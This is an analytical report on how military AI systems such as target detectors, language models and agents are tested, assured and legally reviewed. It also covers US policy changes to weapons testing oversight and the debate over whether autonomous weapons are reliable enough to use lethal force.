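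Next, the testers choose which conditions to vary and how finely. Varying several together in a planned pattern can reveal effects that they could miss by changing one at a time. For example, they might test each of two cameras at each of two angles.

| Share of launchers found | Shallow angle | Steep angle |
|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 92% | 85% |
| New camera | 88% | 40% |

The steep angle lowers the score by 7 points with the old camera, and the new camera lowers it by 4 points at the shallow angle. Someone who tested each change separately would expect about 81% with both, but the actual score is 40%. A planned pattern of tests could also have separated the effects of the changes in the Air Force's missile program, though it covers only the factors the testers listed.

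The testers then decide which images to keep from the developer. They hold out whole regions, cameras and years, because a random tenth of the images would include near-copies of the training images. With eight regions, they can have the program trained eight times, each time leaving out a different region and testing on it. Suppose it finds 89% of launchers in each of seven regions and 52% in the eighth. The average, 84%, is below the rate in the seven regions and far above the rate in the eighth.

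A test on 40,000 images from eight regions provides only eight data points for predicting performance in a ninth. If each of the nine regions is equally likely to be the hardest, there is roughly a 1 in 9 chance that the program does worse in the new region than in all the others, and the test can't show how much worse. That assumption may not hold for a region at war, which isn't a random draw from the places where engineers could take pictures.

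Once developers see the results, they start adjusting the program to the held-out regions, so testers need some data that developers never see. The US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI, *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), requires an independent test set of this kind, with examples from outside the training distribution and "no common instance" with the training data. The second requirement still allows one video frame in the training data and the next in the test set, because they count as different instances. Holding back a whole region would prevent this overlap.

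Scores on held-out data don't show where the program stops working, so testers also search for that point. If the program works at 45 degrees and fails at 75, they try 60, then the middle of whichever half contains the change. Four rounds narrow the range to less than 2 degrees, provided the program changes from working to failing only once. In differential testing, they run two detectors on the same unlabeled pictures and examine those on which the detectors disagree. If the detectors disagree on 3% of pictures, at least one of them is wrong on each, so one of the two must have an error rate of at least 1.5%. Neither method measures the failure rate in use, because the first concentrates on difficult cases and the second misses every picture on which both detectors make the same mistake.

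Testers may simulate conditions that are hard to arrange, such as snow, night or a launcher in the middle of a town. The Department of Defense requires three checks on a simulator. Verification establishes that it works as its designers intended. Validation establishes that its results match the real world closely enough for a stated use. Accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use.

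Validation should compare the detector's results on real and simulated pictures, as well as check whether the simulated pictures look realistic. Suppose testers fly 200 encounters and recreate them in the simulator. The detector misses 20 launchers in the real pictures and 20 in the simulated ones, a miss rate of 10% in both. If 17 of the misses come from the same encounters, the simulator reproduces much of what makes a launcher hard to find. If only two do, the simulator matches the overall miss rate but predicts which encounters go wrong no better than chance, because 20 misses scattered at random would match two of the real ones on average.

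Even when a simulator matches real flights well, the match has been checked only in conditions that somebody has flown, and testers need the simulator most for conditions that nobody has. A simulator can also leave out how people on board will react. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a dogfighting program that had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation. When the program flew a real aircraft, the test pilots on board kept switching it off. Many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers made the pilots intervene.

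Live trials put real launchers, lorries and decoys in front of the actual camera, while a team tries to hide them. They also test the version of the program that runs on the drone, which may behave differently from the original because engineers often compress a network to fit a small computer, and this can change its outputs. Trials are expensive, so few are run. Forty encounters without a miss are still compatible with a miss rate of about 7%. Test ranges also lack the markets and refugees that a drone may encounter in use. Testers learn more from forty flights if they record the simulator's predictions beforehand and compare them with the results.

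Some trials must include the crews who will use the program. Testers can give some crews the program and others only the pictures, insert wrong reports without warning, and record what each crew gets right and how long it takes. The Department of Defense also wants to know whether users can predict what a system will do, and whether they notice when it is operating outside the conditions in which it performs as expected. An exercise can't reproduce fear, or the weeks of correct reports after which crews stop checking them.

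Once the program is in service, testers compare incoming pictures with the test pictures, count how often crews overrule a report, and check a random sample by hand. Testers find false reports much faster than misses this way. If one picture in 1,000 shows a launcher and the program misses 10% of them, one picture in 10,000 contains a missed launcher. An analyst who reviews 1,000 random pictures has about a 10% chance of finding one. The Department of Defense requires plans for this stage, including criteria for retesting, and wants systems to be able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

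### Assurance cases

These steps produce hundreds of results. An *assurance case* is a structured argument for why those results justify using the program. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims about what must hold, evidence that bears on those claims, and reasoning that connects the two.

For the launcher program, the main claim might be that it makes no more than one false report per 100 flying hours. The claim holds if five statements are true:

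1. Crews use the program only in its stated domain.
2. It examines no more than 200 non-targets an hour, or 20,000 in 100 hours.
3. It reports no more than 1 in 20,000 of the non-targets in the test conditions as launchers.
4. Objects in the domain are no harder to classify than those in the test.
5. The version in service is the version that the testers examined.

About 60,000 error-free trials would support the third statement, but they are not evidence for the other four. If assessors are 95% sure of each statement, they may be only 75% sure of all five together (77% if the doubts are independent). Richard and colleagues worry most about arguments that connect evidence to a claim badly, because good test results can then create an appearance of assurance. That would happen here if all 60,000 trials were over desert and the assessors never asked whether the fourth statement held over farmland.

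An assurance case can fail when the people writing it set out to confirm that a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although a safety case for the aircraft type had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed key dangers, and that the work had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying. Independent reviewers can reduce this risk by looking for ways each statement could be false.

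### Runtime assurance

Engineers can sometimes avoid having to prove much about a learned program by using *runtime assurance*. A simpler component, which they can check thoroughly, monitors the program as it runs and takes over before the program breaks a rule.

Suppose a learned program steers a drone that has to stay inside a fixed area. A checker reads the drone's position twice a second and turns the drone back if it comes too close to the edge. At 20 metres a second, the drone can travel 10 metres between readings. Turning takes up to 60 metres, and the position may be wrong by 10 metres, so the checker has to act at least 80 metres from the edge. As long as these numbers hold and the checker works, the drone will stay inside the area no matter what the learned program does. If an opponent jams satellite navigation and the position error grows to 500 metres, the drone could leave the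 area.

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement with human pilots since 2014. Some F-16 fighters carry a system that takes control and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

Like other simple backups, a checker can enforce only rules about what instruments can measure, so it can't determine whether an object is a launcher. It also needs a safe action to fall back on, such as turning a drone round. An air-defence battery may not have one, because holding its fire may let a missile through.

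### Civil aviation and road vehicles

Developers of critical aviation software traditionally trace each part of the code to a written requirement. They can't do this with a neural network, because no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore worked out an approach called *learning assurance*. Developers define the operating domain, show that their data cover it, check the training process, measure how well the model handles new data, and test it again on the hardware that will run it in the aircraft.

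EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not those that act more independently. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning its work into formal specifications. Learning assurance is therefore more developed than most military guidance on training data, but it doesn't yet have a long record of certified systems.

For cars, the international standard ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 (2022) covers danger from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera program that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the known hazardous situations by improving the design or narrowing the domain. They look for unknown ones with varied tests and road driving,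 and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small. They can't measure that risk directly because rare surprises are so hard to count.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI in cars, covering the data, the training, monitoring after sale and the assurance argument. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO later converts into a full standard or withdraws. Neither document sets a single acceptable error rate for all systems, so developers have to choose and defend their own.

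These civil methods would cover most of the launcher program's evaluation, but ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to other standards, and military testers have to treat such attacks as normal operating conditions. Armed forces also largely test and approve their own weapons, whereas an airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator independent of its manufacturer and operator has certified the design.

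### What American guidance covers

In 2023 the National Academies found that the US Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and recommended that it put a senior officer or official in charge of AI testing. The 2024 manual set out much of such a process for all the services. It requires independent test data, checks on simulators, access to the developer's data and models, tests of how the system handles deliberate attempts to deceive it, and evaluation of the system together with the people who use it.

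The manual focuses on models that, like the launcher program, learn from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI (such as language models) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) until test methods for them mature.

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook recommends assurance cases, runtime assurance and adversarial testing for autonomous systems. It also acknowledges that black-box components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". But its recommendations are optional. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, notes that the department's policies are mandatory but its guidance generally isn't.

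The guidebook excludes decision aids that don't physically act. A language model that ranks targets for a commander falls outside both documents because it is generative AI and only advises. The Maven Smart System, which the United States used in the war with Iran, contains such a model.

### Who is left to do the testing

The manual came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee the armed forces' testing of their own weapons. CBS News reports that, by law, no weapon system can go into full production without the office's approval. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

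Published figures for the size of the cut differ. CBS News gives 118 civilians before it, while GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, some of which were presumably vacant. A letter by members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites that GAO figure and GAO's count of programmes under oversight, which fell from 265 to 173. Although there were fewer programmes, the number per authorised civilian post nearly tripled, from 2.1 before the cut to 5.8 after it.

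Hegseth said that the office did redundant work that slowed deployment, and Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports a projected saving of $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to the letter, which calls for the cuts to be reversed, staff also had no access to central test data for about two months after the department ended its contractor's support.

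GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Congress had asked the office for its own account of the effects, but the office missed the deadline and had not delivered one by May 2026, Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports.

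Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might make second opinions worse but might not harm safety, since the individual services still conduct tests. Their argument is more reassuring for a conventional gun than for a learned detector. The launcher program can score 89% or 52% depending on which region the testers hold out, so a second opinion on the choice of test conditions is valuable.

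A separate GAO report, from October 2026, examined ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Officials on six had identified risks in operational use, according to KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Those on four said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and those on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets.

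Ten selected projects can't establish a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. The figure of six isn't necessarily bad news, because a team that looks for risks should find some. The answers about monitoring are more troubling, because tests before deployment can't show how a model will perform after conditions change.

The office meant to help such teams is also understaffed. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Two months later, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to address the shortage, but officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

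### Whether testing costs more lives than it saves

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt the leading AI models within 30 days of their release, according to War on the Rocks. The strategy also set up a board that can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are required by statute. In May the Pentagon raised the number of suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each supplier released a model every three months, evaluators would receive 32 a year. With 30 days for each, they would have two or three to evaluate at any time.

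Officials justify this pace by arguing that fielding systems slowly also leads to deaths. This argument assumes that soldiers die for lack of equipment that already exists or soon could, that testing causes enough of the delay to be worth cutting, and that flaws in a hurried system do less harm than waiting. Hegseth stated the last assumption in a January speech, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

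The first premise is hard to dispute. GAO found that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability, up from 10 years in its 2019 figures. The third premise depends on numbers that people rarely have. Suppose a new system would save five lives a month, and testing would delay it by three months, so the delay would lose about 15 lives. If there is a 10% chance that testing would find a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, testing saves ten lives on average, and immediate fielding looks better. At 20%, testing looks better. Officials need a record of tests to know which figure is closer, and the calculation also changes if they leave out civilians on the other side.

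The second premise is the weakest. GAO calls testing "the canary in the coal mine" because programmes often start with unrealistic plans and the tests merely expose them. It recommends involving testers earlier and testing in repeated cycles, so that faults appear while they are still cheap to fix. The department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the congressional letter, it had acted on none of them by August 2026. War on the Rocks notes that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, so cutting a few weeks of testing may not save much time overall.

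Critics also question whether rushed systems would help. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that rushing to beat China is risky because systems may not work on the battlefield, where opponents will try to counter them. War on the Rocks argues that operators bypass systems they don't trust, so inadequate testing would slow adoption. But it warns that fluent answers make operators defer too much. Both can be true of different people, and without evidence about which is more common, the claim that more testing speeds up adoption is plausible but unproven.

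Much of the conflict disappears if more dangerous systems get more testing. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worries that the Pentagon will lose time by testing personnel software as if it were a weapon. An army could also use the launcher program in the regions where it has passed its tests and keep testing it for the others.

### Language models and agents

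When a language model drafts a target nomination several paragraphs long, testers can split the text into checkable statements, such as the coordinates, the type of building and the date of the latest picture. To catch omissions, they also need a list of what the text should have contained, including any evidence that the building is a school.

*Agents*, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps and use other software along the way, are even harder to test. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time and any error spoils the result, the task succeeds only 61% of the time. But an agent may notice a mistake and correct it, so scores on individual steps don't predict how often the whole task will succeed. Testers have to run whole tasks, and repeat each one because the same starting point can lead to different results.

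In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". To see what such a promise could mean, Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions that hold less well for agents. For example, testers usually assume that the system in service is the one they tested. But an agent that keeps a memory changes as it works, even if nobody updates it, and it may use tools or other agents that were not part of the test.

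Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't support broad claims about how such systems behave but could support narrower ones, such as a claim about a tightly bounded mission. They also propose conditions under which evidence expires. They examined methods and didn't test an agent, so their study identifies weak arguments but doesn't measure how often agents fail.

Suppliers also update these models often. Shanahan expects military AI to need updates within hours or days during a war, and suggests that specially qualified people in each unit could do some of the testing. They would know the local conditions better than a distant test centre, but they would have few examples to work with, and a commander would be waiting for the result. CNAS (2025), a think tank study, likewise treats testing as necessary throughout a system's life.

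Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argued in *Testing the Limits* (August 2026) that evaluators should test the model together with its data, interfaces, operators, command structure and tempo, rather than test the model alone. Companies mostly test models in fixed, controlled settings, whereas a military staff may have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs. A good score in a controlled test doesn't establish that the staff can still verify targets under those conditions.

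Evaluators could measure how the pace of nominations affects human review by planting errors while the same staff used the same model at 10, 50 and 250 nominations an hour. If the share of wrong nominations that the staff approved rose from 5% to 40%, tests of the model alone would miss the change because the model would be the same throughout. Evaluators would have to measure errors as well as time. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon claim that new tools cut the time for validating information about civilians by 97% in an exercise, and point out that saving time isn't the same as improving accuracy.

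For narrow detectors, their proposal is close to what the 2024 manual already requires. It would change more for language models, which the manual leaves out. The main difficulties are that results for a whole headquarters may not carry over to another with different staff and databases, and that a bad result doesn't show which part to fix, so evaluators would still have to test the parts separately. They would also have to repeat the combined test when a commander doubled the number of nominations per hour, even if nobody had changed the software.

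## What fitness for lethal force requires

How many mistakes a user can tolerate from a program depends on what they use it for. A program that finds 89% of launchers in seven regions and 52% in an eighth may still be useful in all eight to an analyst who is deciding where to send a drone for a closer look. A commander who wants to know that a valley is empty before helicopters fly through it would find the program no use in the eighth region and not much use in the other seven, where it misses one launcher in nine.

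Fitness for use is therefore a relation between a system, a task, a set of conditions and a tolerated rate of error. If $e(S, T, C)$ is how often system $S$ makes a certain kind of error at task $T$ in conditions $C$, and $\varepsilon$ is the rate that the user can tolerate, then the system is fit when

$$e(S, T, C) \le \varepsilon$$

The claim that a system is fit for combat is incomplete without stated limits on its errors, just as the claim that a rope is strong enough means nothing without a stated load. A weapon needs at least two limits, because attacking the wrong object and failing to attack the right one are different errors.

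Engineers can estimate the left-hand side, but the tolerance has to come from whoever bears or answers for the consequences. Suppose $F$ is the harm from attacking something that isn't a target, $M$ is the harm from sparing something that is, and $p$ is the probability that the object is a target. Attacking does less expected harm than holding fire when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

For a ship under missile attack, failing to fire at an incoming missile might be 99 times as bad as firing a burst into an empty sky, so firing makes sense whenever the probability that a missile is there exceeds 1%. If killing a bystander in a town is 19 times as bad as letting a fighter go, firing makes sense only when the probability that the target is a fighter exceeds 95%.

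The calculation needs a value of $p$ that is accurate in the conditions at hand, and confidence scores often aren't. It also allows enough military benefit to outweigh civilian deaths, which the law permits only for incidental harm and never for a deliberate attack on civilians. When attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, the law requires them to treat the person as one, but it doesn't define doubt as a percentage.

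### Three legal rules and what testers can measure

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern most decisions to attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out in detail. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty, but it accepts the basic rules as binding custom.

*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Somebody can check whether a picture shows a tank by walking up to the vehicle, so testers can label 1,000 pictures and count a system's mistakes. It is much harder to tell whether a person is surrendering. The treaty protects anybody who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and anybody too badly wounded to fight, but a man with his arms in the air may be giving up, waving to a friend or climbing a wall. Testers could stage surrenders with actors and measure how often a system recognises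 them. That would be worth doing, but the score would cover only the kinds of surrender the testers thought of.

Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and lawyers disagree about when that begins and ends. If two legal advisers label the same picture differently, a test can measure only how often the system agrees with one of them.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Evaluators can check forecasts of harm against what happened. If planners predicted an average of two civilian deaths per strike across 200 strikes and investigators found an average of five, the forecasts were too low. But there is no agreed correct answer to whether the expected harm is "excessive". Suppose 20 experienced commanders consider the same planned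 strike, and 12 call it excessive while eight call it acceptable. Engineers could train a model to predict the majority's answer, perhaps very accurately, but it would be predicting opinion. The answer also depends on facts that a picture of the target doesn't show. Destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage on the morning when an enemy column is due to cross it and almost none the next day.

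*Precautions* are steps attackers must take before and during an attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. Much of this leaves records, so evaluators can find out how old the latest picture was, whether anybody consulted a second source, and how long an abort order takes to reach the weapon. If the order takes 12 seconds and the operator first sees a child 8 seconds before impact, it will arrive too late to cancel the attack. But deciding what is feasible takes judgement, and the answer can change when a new tool makes a check quicker.

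Good measurements on all three rules don't make an attack lawful. For example, a drone may correctly identify a tank, but striking it could be unlawful if it is parked against the wall of a crowded hospital.

### A gun at sea, a drone over fields and a search in a town

Many warships carry a radar-directed gun that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, because the crew may have only seconds. Its targets are small, low, very fast and heading for the ship, and hardly anything civilian moves like that. Distinction therefore depends on measurements of speed, height and course, which testers can check with practice missiles. Proportionality seldom matters far from shore. Even so, the gun is fit only under certain conditions, and it is less suitable when friendly aircraft are near the line of fire. In 1996, one on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was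 towing a practice target, though the crew survived.

A drone that hunts armoured vehicles in open country has a harder task. Testers can check whether it identifies tanks correctly, and civilians don't drive tanks, but some tanks are wrecks, some are now used by the drone's own side, and some have crews who are trying to surrender. Armoured ambulances also look much like troop carriers. Testers should count these errors separately, because a total error rate of 2% doesn't show how often the system hits a wreck, which wastes a warhead, and how often it hits an ambulance, which kills people the law protects.

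Searching for fighters in a town is the hardest of these tasks, because a camera can't see whether someone is a fighter. Many fighters wear ordinary clothes, and some civilians carry guns. When fighters are a small share of the population, even a low false-positive rate produces many false reports. Suppose 100 of 20,000 people are fighters, and a program finds 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It correctly identifies 90 fighters but also reports 199 civilians as fighters. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 20 civilians, but nearly one report in five would still be wrong.

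The test labels are also doubtful. They usually come from analysts, because nobody can approach each person to find out whether they are a fighter. If a tenth of the people whom analysts labelled as fighters were civilians, a program that reproduced the labels perfectly would score 100% on the test, but a tenth of the people it reported as fighters would be civilians.

### Legal review of new weapons

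Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". This wording lets a reviewer judge fitness relative to the circumstances of use, for example by approving a weapon for the open sea and forbidding it in a harbour. But the article doesn't prescribe a method or require states to use an outside reviewer or publish anything. Reviewers also consider only a weapon's normal, expected use, not every possible misuse.

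Lawyers can judge much about a bullet from its design, but for a learned detector they need error rates in each set of conditions, so the legal review can be no more reliable than the tests that supply them. Somebody also has to decide when retraining has changed a model enough to make it a new weapon. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a paper by scholars at Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, argues that evaluators should make this decision throughout a weapon's life and repeat some tests whenever it is deployed somewhere new.

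The United States isn't bound by Article 36, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons, and it has been trying to speed some of them up. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete these reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The time limit doesn't shorten the tests, which take place before the 10 days begin.

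Once a weapon has had one safety review, the armed services may not carry out another for the same configuration and purpose unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to the Department of War's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Avoiding duplicate work is sensible if the new conditions resemble the old ones. But for a learned system, a new place can be a material change even when the hardware, software and task stay the same, and officials who think of "configuration" as equipment could miss it.

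### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and why to switch the weapon on. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, although many people believe it does.

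The testing requirements are more specific. Testers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon also has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers have to examine it again. These requirements address most of the problems with learned perception, but they set no error rate, and nobody can test against every countermeasure an opponent may invent.

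Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for "urgent military need", but Congress must now be told of any waiver. Some defensive weapons under human supervision, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, don't need the senior reviews.

The directive covers only weapons, so it leaves out software that proposes targets. Suppose such software mistakes a school for a barracks, an officer approves the target, and a guided missile flies to the coordinates. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. It may have passed every test the directive requires, but the error happened before the missile was involved.

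A new version of the directive may be on its way or already exist. In early June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum from the same period gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish-language reprint of a Bloomberg report. The 90 days ran out in early September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. The law requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so the committees may know more.

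### The argument that current systems are not reliable enough

Critics of autonomous weapons often say that today's systems are too unreliable to kill people without human approval. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can put an upper limit on a learned system's error rate in unfamiliar conditions.
2. War regularly produces unfamiliar conditions.
3. A wrongful killing can't be undone.
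4. It is unjustified to use a weapon that may do irreversible harm if nobody can limit how often it will do so wrongly.

It follows that using such a system is unjustified. People usually leave the last premise unstated, although most of the disagreement is about it.

The claim about error rates is right if the only evidence is a test, because a test can't show how often a system will err in cases that could never have appeared in it. But designers can limit the harm without knowing the error rate. A drone with one warhead can make at most one wrong strike, and a simple device can stop it from leaving a fixed area. These limits help less when an army buys 1,000 drones with the same parameters, because one unfamiliar kind of lorry could cause all of them to make the same mistake on the same day.

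Another possibility is to accept that a system will sometimes fail and focus on making its failures harmless. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends this when testers can't quantify the risk exactly. The drone over open country could fail safely by holding fire whenever something looks unusual, provided it can detect that. Holding fire wouldn't be safe for the gun at sea, because a missile is on its way.

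War produces unfamiliar conditions much more often for some weapons than for others. A weapon that defends a ship may face a faster missile, but the missile still has to fly towards the ship. For a weapon used in a town, the people, their clothes, behaviour and reasons for being in the street can all change within a week.

Every weapon, including a rifle, can do irreversible harm, so irreversibility alone can't show that autonomous weapons are worse. But it does rule out the usual way of improving software, which is to release it early and fix what goes wrong. That method works for a shopping website, which can recover from a thousand bad recommendations while its engineers find the fault.

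The last premise seems too strong. Nobody has put an upper limit on how often a 19-year-old soldier will shoot the wrong person in a first battle, yet armies send 19-year-olds into battle. A critic can instead adopt a weaker premise, that a weapon is unjustified unless there is good reason to think it will wrongly harm no more people than the available alternatives would. That premise is easier to defend, but it makes the argument depend on how the weapon compares with those alternatives.

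### The comparison with people

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that machines could do better than human soldiers. People in combat are frightened, angry and tired, and they may shoot first to save themselves. A robot has no fear of death, so its designers can have it hold fire until it is surer of the target, even if that means losing the robot. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He expects machines to break the rules less often than people do, though not to be perfect, and he has favoured a moratorium until they can meet that standard.

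The survey covers misconduct, but learned perception mostly fails through misidentification. A robot that never takes revenge can still mistake a shovel for a rifle. Holding fire until it is sure also works only if its confidence scores fall when it is likely to be wrong. Arkin's argument is therefore strongest for tasks where recognition is easy and human temper is the main danger, and those tasks are probably not common enough to support it.

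A fair comparison also has to judge the system and soldiers under the same conditions. Comparing a system's test score with soldiers' mistakes in battle is unfair, and comparing the system's worst day with an imaginary soldier who never errs is just as unfair. Suppose evaluators had measured these rates of wrongful attack (the numbers are invented).

| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
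|---|---|---|
| System | 2% | 25% |
| Soldiers | 8% | 12% |

If a share $q$ of encounters happens in changed conditions, the system's overall rate is $2 + 23q$ percent and the soldiers' is $8 + 4q$ percent. The system does less harm than the soldiers when $q$ is below 6/19, or about 32%, and more when it is above. An army could do better than either alone by using the system in familiar conditions and soldiers elsewhere, if somebody could tell in time which conditions applied.

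Real evaluators lack most of the figures in this table. There is no agreed human error rate for targeting, and $q$ depends on an opponent who benefits from raising it. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends that testers compare a weapon with the available alternatives. Such comparisons would begin to supply the missing figures.

If a system makes possible an attack that nobody would otherwise have carried out, the right comparison is with no attack, rather than with an attack by soldiers. A system that has half the soldiers' error rate but attacks four times as often will wrongly attack twice as many people. More attacks might end a war sooner, but that claim needs its own evidence.

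Military leaders also see a risk in abstaining. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), Gen. Dagvin Anderson, who heads US Africa Command, called the idea of AI taking over lethal responsibilities from people "ghoulish", but thought it foolish not to adopt the technology because adversaries will. According to NDTV, American targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, similarly states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

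This reply works only if the systems are good enough to give an advantage. It can also contribute to the security dilemma described in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, in which each state hurries to deploy weapons because it fears the others will, and all of them test less. AI makes this worse because outsiders can't tell what software a drone runs by looking at it. The paper suggests that states publicly commit to testing and share how they do it, without revealing technical details. Such commitments would be hard to verify, again because outsiders can't see the software.

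### Limits on place, time and target

Commanders can reduce uncertainty by restricting where, for how long and against what a weapon may be used. Suppose an anti-tank drone recognises 90% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for them. An area of farmland that civilians have fled contains 40 armoured vehicles and 60 others. On average, the drone would make 36 correct reports and 0.6 wrong ones, so 98% of its reports would be correct. If the commander extends the area to include a main road with 4,000 civilian vehicles, the wrong reports would rise to about 40, and only 47% of all reports would be correct.

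A time limit matters because the count of vehicles goes out of date. Scouts may have counted the 60 vehicles correctly at dawn, but by noon a column of refugees could be crossing the fields. Restricting the drone to armoured vehicles removes most questions about who is a fighter, though it could still attack armoured ambulances or crews who are surrendering.

Limits on a system's use are probably the best answer to the claim that errors in war can't be bounded, because they let evaluators test the system in conditions close to those of use. They help less in an inhabited town, where nobody can mark out an area that contains only fighters. A commander who is losing will also be tempted to enlarge the permitted area.

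Armies can also widen the limits gradually. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* quotes a proposal for "graded autonomy", which compares weapons with junior doctors who take on riskier tasks as they gain experience. The comparison is slightly too favorable to weapons, because a hospital expects a doctor's competence with one patient to carry over to the next, while the radar experiments show that a detector's competence can carry over poorly to a new scene.

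### How tempo multiplies errors

A tolerance stated as a percentage hides the number of people affected. If $N$ is the number of nominations a day and $e$ the share that are wrong, the number of wrong ones is

$$W = N \times e$$

If a system nominates 1,000 targets a day with an error rate of 2%, 20 nominations are wrong each day. At 5,000 a day, 100 are wrong, and engineers would have to cut the error rate to 0.4% to keep the number at 20. Reviewers catch some of these mistakes, though perhaps fewer when they have less time for each nomination.

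Lt. Col. Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that in a 2026 exercise in Morocco, a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes with an AI-driven platform. If a team made decisions one after another for eight hours a day and 2% were wrong, it would make about one wrong decision every two or three weeks at the old pace and about three a day at the new one. This assumes that the team uses the time it saves to make more decisions, which is up to commanders. A person approved the target in the exercise, and the team could have spent another ten minutes checking it and still finished far sooner than before.

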